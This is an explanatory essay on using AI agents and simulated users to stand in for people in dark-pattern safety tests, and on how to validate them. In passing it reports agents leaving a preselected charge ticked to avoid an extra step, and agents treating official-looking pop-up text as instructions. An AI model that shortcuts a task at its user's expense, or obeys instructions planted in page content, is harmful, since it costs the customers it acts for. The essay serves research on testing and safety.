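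Simulated users are most misleading for anyone choosing between two designs when they get the direction of an effect wrong. With personas that described how people behave in the situation under test, Gemini 2.5 Flash revealed information about 50 times as often on the formal web page as on the casual one (a score of 1 out of 100), the reverse of what people do. With only demographic facts, the same model got the direction right but exaggerated the effect, revealing information about 11 times as often on the casual page. A developer can scale down an exaggerated effect after measuring a few real people, but a reversed effect would lead to the wrong choice of design.

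Prompts can reduce some of these failures. Seshadri and colleagues found that telling simulated customers to be less polite brought the agent's results closer to its results with real people in some of the worst-fitting groups. Zhou and colleagues told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, express uncertainty, push back and show frustration. The share of polite messages fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the 11% for people on the same tasks. But the share expressing uncertainty rose from 7% to 13%, further from the 6% for people, and the overall index of resemblance to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

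A prompt can also change the reasons a simulated user gives without changing its decision much. In one of Li and colleagues' tests, simulated users had to decide whether to admit to shoplifting. When the prompt told them to weigh costs and benefits as ordinary people do, the number who mentioned a "benefit" rose from 13 to 61 out of 100, but the number who chose not to admit it rose only from 79 to 90.

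Prompting a simulated user to make human mistakes is like programming the machine in Turing's imitation game to make deliberate arithmetic errors. A real customer may leave out an order number because the email is hard to find, and will supply it once the agent explains where to look. A simulated customer told to leave it out may supply it as soon as the agent asks, so the test can't show whether the explanation helps.

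## When can an agent stand in for people in a safety test?

A company can test whether its checkout page misleads customers by recruiting people to try it or by sending an agent through it many times. Agents don't need recruiting, and a team can rerun them on the same page after every change to the site. Guo and colleagues also want to avoid exposing people to harmful designs, so they propose testing with agents first, then running more cautious experiments with people.

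Even an imperfect agent may improve on the methods companies use now. Li and colleagues note that product teams usually assess security and privacy risks with checklists and similar methods, which take a lot of work and miss whatever the assessor doesn't think of.

Saving money is a weaker reason to replace people with agents. In *SusBench*, each participant received a $15 gift card for 10 to 20 tasks, or roughly $1 per task, although the researchers also had to recruit and supervise them. Guo and colleagues limit their proposal to shoppers like their participants, and they tested only agents without personas.

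### Equal failure rates, different repairs

In an invented example, a travel website preselects a $12 insurance charge that nobody in the test wants. Forty of 100 people keep the charge, and so do 40 of 100 agents. The people keep it because they don't notice it. The agents notice it but leave the box ticked because unticking it would add a step before checkout. (Two of the agents that Tang and colleagues tested did this with a ticked consent box.) The company then tries two fixes separately.

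| Condition | People who keep the charge | Agents that keep the charge |
|---|---|---|
| Original page | 40 of 100 | 40 of 100 |
| Larger label on the charge | 15 of 100 | 40 of 100 |
| Original page, with agents told to decline extras | 40 of 100 | 2 of 100 |

A company that tested only agents would discard the larger label as useless. If 10,000 people a month buy through the page, 2,500 of them would then pay a total of $30,000 a month for insurance that the label would have led them to decline. The instruction to decline extras does nothing for people who shop for themselves, though it would look like a nearly complete solution in a test of agents alone. The company could not have told from the equal rates on the original page which repair protects people.

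The size of the mistake depends on the gap between agents and people, meaning the agents' failure rate minus the people's:

estimated effect of a repair = true effect + (gap on the new page − gap on the old page)

The label's true effect is −25 points, but the estimated effect is 0 because the gap between the agent and people grows from 0 points on the page without the label to 25 points on the page with it. A gap of the same size on both pages would have cancelled out, as constant errors do in simulated survey experiments.

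Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026), in *This human study did not involve human subjects*, warn more generally that a model's predictions can be accurate on average and still distort a comparison if its errors vary with whatever the researchers are comparing. In a simulation they cite, a model's labels were 90% accurate, but an analysis that used them in place of human labels was off by roughly 30%, and its 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only about 40% of the time.

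### How a harmful design can pass

If an agent resists a trick better than people do, a safety test that relies on it will pass some pages that harm people. The GPT-5 agent in *SusBench* avoided every pop-up advertisement, while people clicked on 14% of them. A test that rejected a page only when this agent failed to avoid the pop-up would have passed every page with those advertisements.

Running the agent more often reduces uncertainty about the agent's failure rate, but not about people's. If an agent never fails in 300 runs on a page, its true failure rate there is probably below 1%, but people's could still be 14%. Li and colleagues left significance tests out of their study for a related reason: they could have made almost any difference significant by running more simulations.

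An average can also hide the people at greatest risk. Suppose that 10 of the 100 people who saw the larger insurance label were over 70. The 15 who kept the charge could be 9 of the 90 younger people (10%) and 6 of the 10 older ones (60%). Agents that also failed 15% of the time would match the average, but their results would not show how often the older people failed. Guo and colleagues cite research in which older shoppers were more susceptible to false urgency and less educated people were more susceptible to several other dark patterns, but their own participants were all under 38.

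In the studies that Hullman and colleagues review, language models also tend to simulate older and disadvantaged people less accurately. Rothschild, Marlar and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible AI Integration in Survey Research*, suspect that simulated answers are generally least accurate for the groups that cost most to reach. If so, agents are least reliable for the groups where they would save researchers the most money.

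### Stand-ins go out of date

A validation study covers only the model, prompt and software it tested, and providers often update models without telling their users. Li and colleagues found that the same kind of persona in the prompt can bring one model closer to people and move another further away, so a company can't assume that personas chosen for one model will work on the next.

People also change. Some participants in *SusBench* said they had learned to look out for preselected boxes or to close pop-ups by instinct. An agent that never changed could therefore stop matching the people it once matched.

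Developers also have good reasons to make agents less like people. Guo and colleagues want developers to reward agents for avoiding manipulative designs as well as for completing tasks. A customer who sends an agent to buy a plane ticket wants it to untick the insurance box, but a researcher using the same agent to represent customers needs it to miss the box about as often as they do. Improving the agent for customers can therefore make it a worse stand-in for them.

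One solution is to use a resistant agent for shopping and a different one for testing. A research team could also keep an older open model unchanged, so that unannounced updates don't affect it. Neither approach makes the testing agent err for the same reasons people do. The older model would still leave the insurance box ticked because unticking it was not part of the task, whereas people would miss the box because its label was small.

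Guo and colleagues also suggest training agents on examples of the dark patterns that defeat them. Researchers would then need new pages to compare agents with people, because the benchmark's pages are public and developers could train on them.

### When people are safe but agents are not

A page that doesn't fool people can still fool an agent. In *DECEPTICON*, for example, false claims of popularity worked on every agent more than three times as often as on people. Cuvin and colleagues also cite earlier work in which pop-ups that people usually ignore often misled agents, which tended to treat official-looking text as instructions. A shop that tested such a page only on people could conclude that it was safe and then mislead most of the agents its customers sent.

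Testing an agent on one dark pattern at a time can also give false reassurance. Ersoy and colleagues tested 79 scenarios that combined two, three or four dark patterns. Some patterns that had never worked on their own worked in certain combinations. Real shops often use several at once, so an agent that resists each pattern separately may still fail at an ordinary checkout.

A website used by both people and agents therefore needs two tests, one for each group. The test for agents needs to use the same agents that customers use, running on the same software, but these agents don't have to resemble people because they aren't standing in for them.

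### How close a match does each use need?

| Use | The match it needs | What people still have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Finding possible problems | Agents fail on many of the pages that mislead people | Inspect the flagged pages and a sample of the others |
| Ranking designs | The gap between agents and people stays nearly the same from one design to the next | Try the leading designs |
| Estimating how many people a design harms | Agents and people have the same failure rate in each group of users | Provide a sample to check or correct the estimate |
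| Certifying that a design is safe | Agents almost never pass a design that harms any group | Take the deciding test |

An agent needs to match people least closely when it is used only to find possible problems, because a person checks the results. Suppose 50 of a site's 1,000 pages mislead people, and an agent flags 80 pages, including 35 of those 50. A reviewer can find the 35 by reading 80 pages instead of 1,000, even if the agent failed on them for different reasons than people do. The other 15 are among the 920 unflagged pages. The reviewer can't assume that an unflagged page is safe, but can estimate how many are misleading by inspecting a random sample of the 920.

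Ranking designs is riskier because the designs may differ in a feature that affects only people or only agents, as the insurance label did. For testing customer-service agents, Zhou and colleagues recommend comparing the agents on many tasks with simulated customers, then having real people complete a smaller set that includes easy and hard tasks from each area. Researchers would report whether the ranking stayed the same. Agreement among several simulators would show that a result doesn't depend on one model or prompt, but the simulators could still share a mistake.

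Estimating harm requires accurate rates, not just an accurate ranking. If the agents' rates are wrong, researchers can correct them using data from a random sample of people, as they can with a simulated survey. The correction applies only to the kinds of page and user in the sample.

Certification is the most demanding use of an agent, because wrongly passing a page puts everyone who visits it at risk. Hullman and colleagues accept simulation for exploratory work, such as choosing which hypothesis to test on people. They argue that a close match in earlier studies can't justify using simulated participants alone to confirm a result. Researchers would have to know that the model's errors don't affect the quantity they want to measure, and if they knew that, they would have little need for the simulation.

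Some safety rules don't depend on how people react. If a rule forbids preselected charges, an agent only has to detect whether the box for a charge is already ticked when the page loads. The agent is inspecting the page, so it doesn't matter whether the ticked box would mislead it.

### Designing a validation study

Before collecting data, researchers should decide what they will use the agents for and how large a difference from people they can accept. Rothschild and colleagues likewise advise setting performance thresholds before using a model. Researchers can then use an equivalence test to check whether the agents' failure rate is close enough to people's.

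The next step is to define which pages the result should cover. Hullman and colleagues describe a method for this by Manning and Horton. Researchers list every situation they care about by combining features, then draw a random sample. They use part of the sample to choose the best prompts and the rest to measure how well those prompts predict people's behaviour. For example, nine dark patterns, twenty page layouts and five prices make 900 possible pages. A random sample would support conclusions about those 900, but not about a tenth dark pattern.

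People and agents should then attempt the same pages, with enough people on each page to measure how much people agree with each other. Researchers can split the people randomly into two groups and compare the groups' failure rates on each page. The agreement between the two groups is the human-to-human ceiling for the agents. Zhou and colleagues recruited three groups separately, which also let them check whether their findings depended on who took part.

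Each page also needs a repaired version, such as one with a larger label or an unticked box, and each person should see only one version. The researchers can then compare how much the repair changes the failure rates of people and agents. This comparison would have exposed the problem with the insurance page, where the larger label lowered people's failure rate by 25 points but did not change the agents'. The study should also include some changes that make pages worse, because otherwise an agent that improves after any change would look like a good match.

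Such a study need not be very expensive. Showing two versions of 60 pages to 30 people each requires 3,600 attempts. At 15 attempts per person and *SusBench*'s pay rate, the study would need 240 participants and $3,600 to pay them. If the attempts were independent and the repairs worked about as well as the insurance label, the study would measure the repairs' average effect to within about 3 percentage points. Thirty people per version would be too few to judge the repair of any single page.

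Researchers should recruit more people from higher-risk groups than a proportional sample would include, and report each group's results separately. If 6 of 10 older people fail, the 95% confidence interval for their failure rate runs from about 26% to 88%, which is too wide to tell whether any agent matches them.

The team should rerun the agents on a fixed set of pages after each change to the model, prompt or software. Rothschild and colleagues also recommend running such checks at regular intervals, because a provider may change a model without notice. If the results shift, the team needs new data from people before it relies on the agents again. Stable results show only that the agents haven't changed on those pages, so the team should also repeat the test with people from time to time.

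Agents are hardest to validate for the designs where the ethical reason to use them is strongest. Guo and colleagues checked their designs to exclude extreme shaming language that might distress participants. If a design is too harmful to show anyone, researchers can't find out whether agents respond to it as people would. They can validate the agents on milder versions, but must then assume that the match holds for the severe one. It may be better to reject such a design without testing it.

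### Published standards

The most detailed guidance comes from survey research, in a report by Rothschild and colleagues commissioned by the American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR). They rank three uses of simulated respondents by risk. Testing a questionnaire before people see it is the least risky, filling in missing answers is riskier, and replacing people altogether is the riskiest. For the last use, they recommend including at least some human respondents.

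They also list four things to evaluate: whether the model is doing the intended task, how well it does it, whether small changes in the prompt alter the results, and whether repeated runs agree. They set no universal pass mark, because the acceptable error depends on the task. They warn against relying on language models alone to judge other language models' output, since models tend to favour model-written text.

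Other measures focus on disclosure. AAPOR's *Summary of changes for membership vote* (2026) proposes that researchers identify AI-generated responses, explain how they created them and report how many human responses each estimate is based on. Gallup, a polling company that is testing simulated responses, promises to label them and says that simulated and human responses "are not interchangeable". With disclosure, readers can see that a safety claim came from agents, but they still need validation data to judge whether it is true of people.

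The 2026 edition of ISO 20252, the international standard for market, opinion and social research, adds requirements for AI policies and monitoring, according to Research Live's *AI, automation and data quality additions to ISO 20252*. More than 400 research agencies hold certificates under the standard. Like the AAPOR guidance, it was written for research agencies, not for companies testing whether a product is safe.

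Car safety offers a model for a stricter standard. Regulators accept crash-test dummies in place of people but specify how each dummy must respond, for example when its head drops onto a steel plate. They also require different dummies for frontal and side impacts, and for adults and children, because a dummy that responds like a person in one kind of crash may not do so in another. A comparable standard for agents would specify which types of design, user groups and model version each agent had been validated for.
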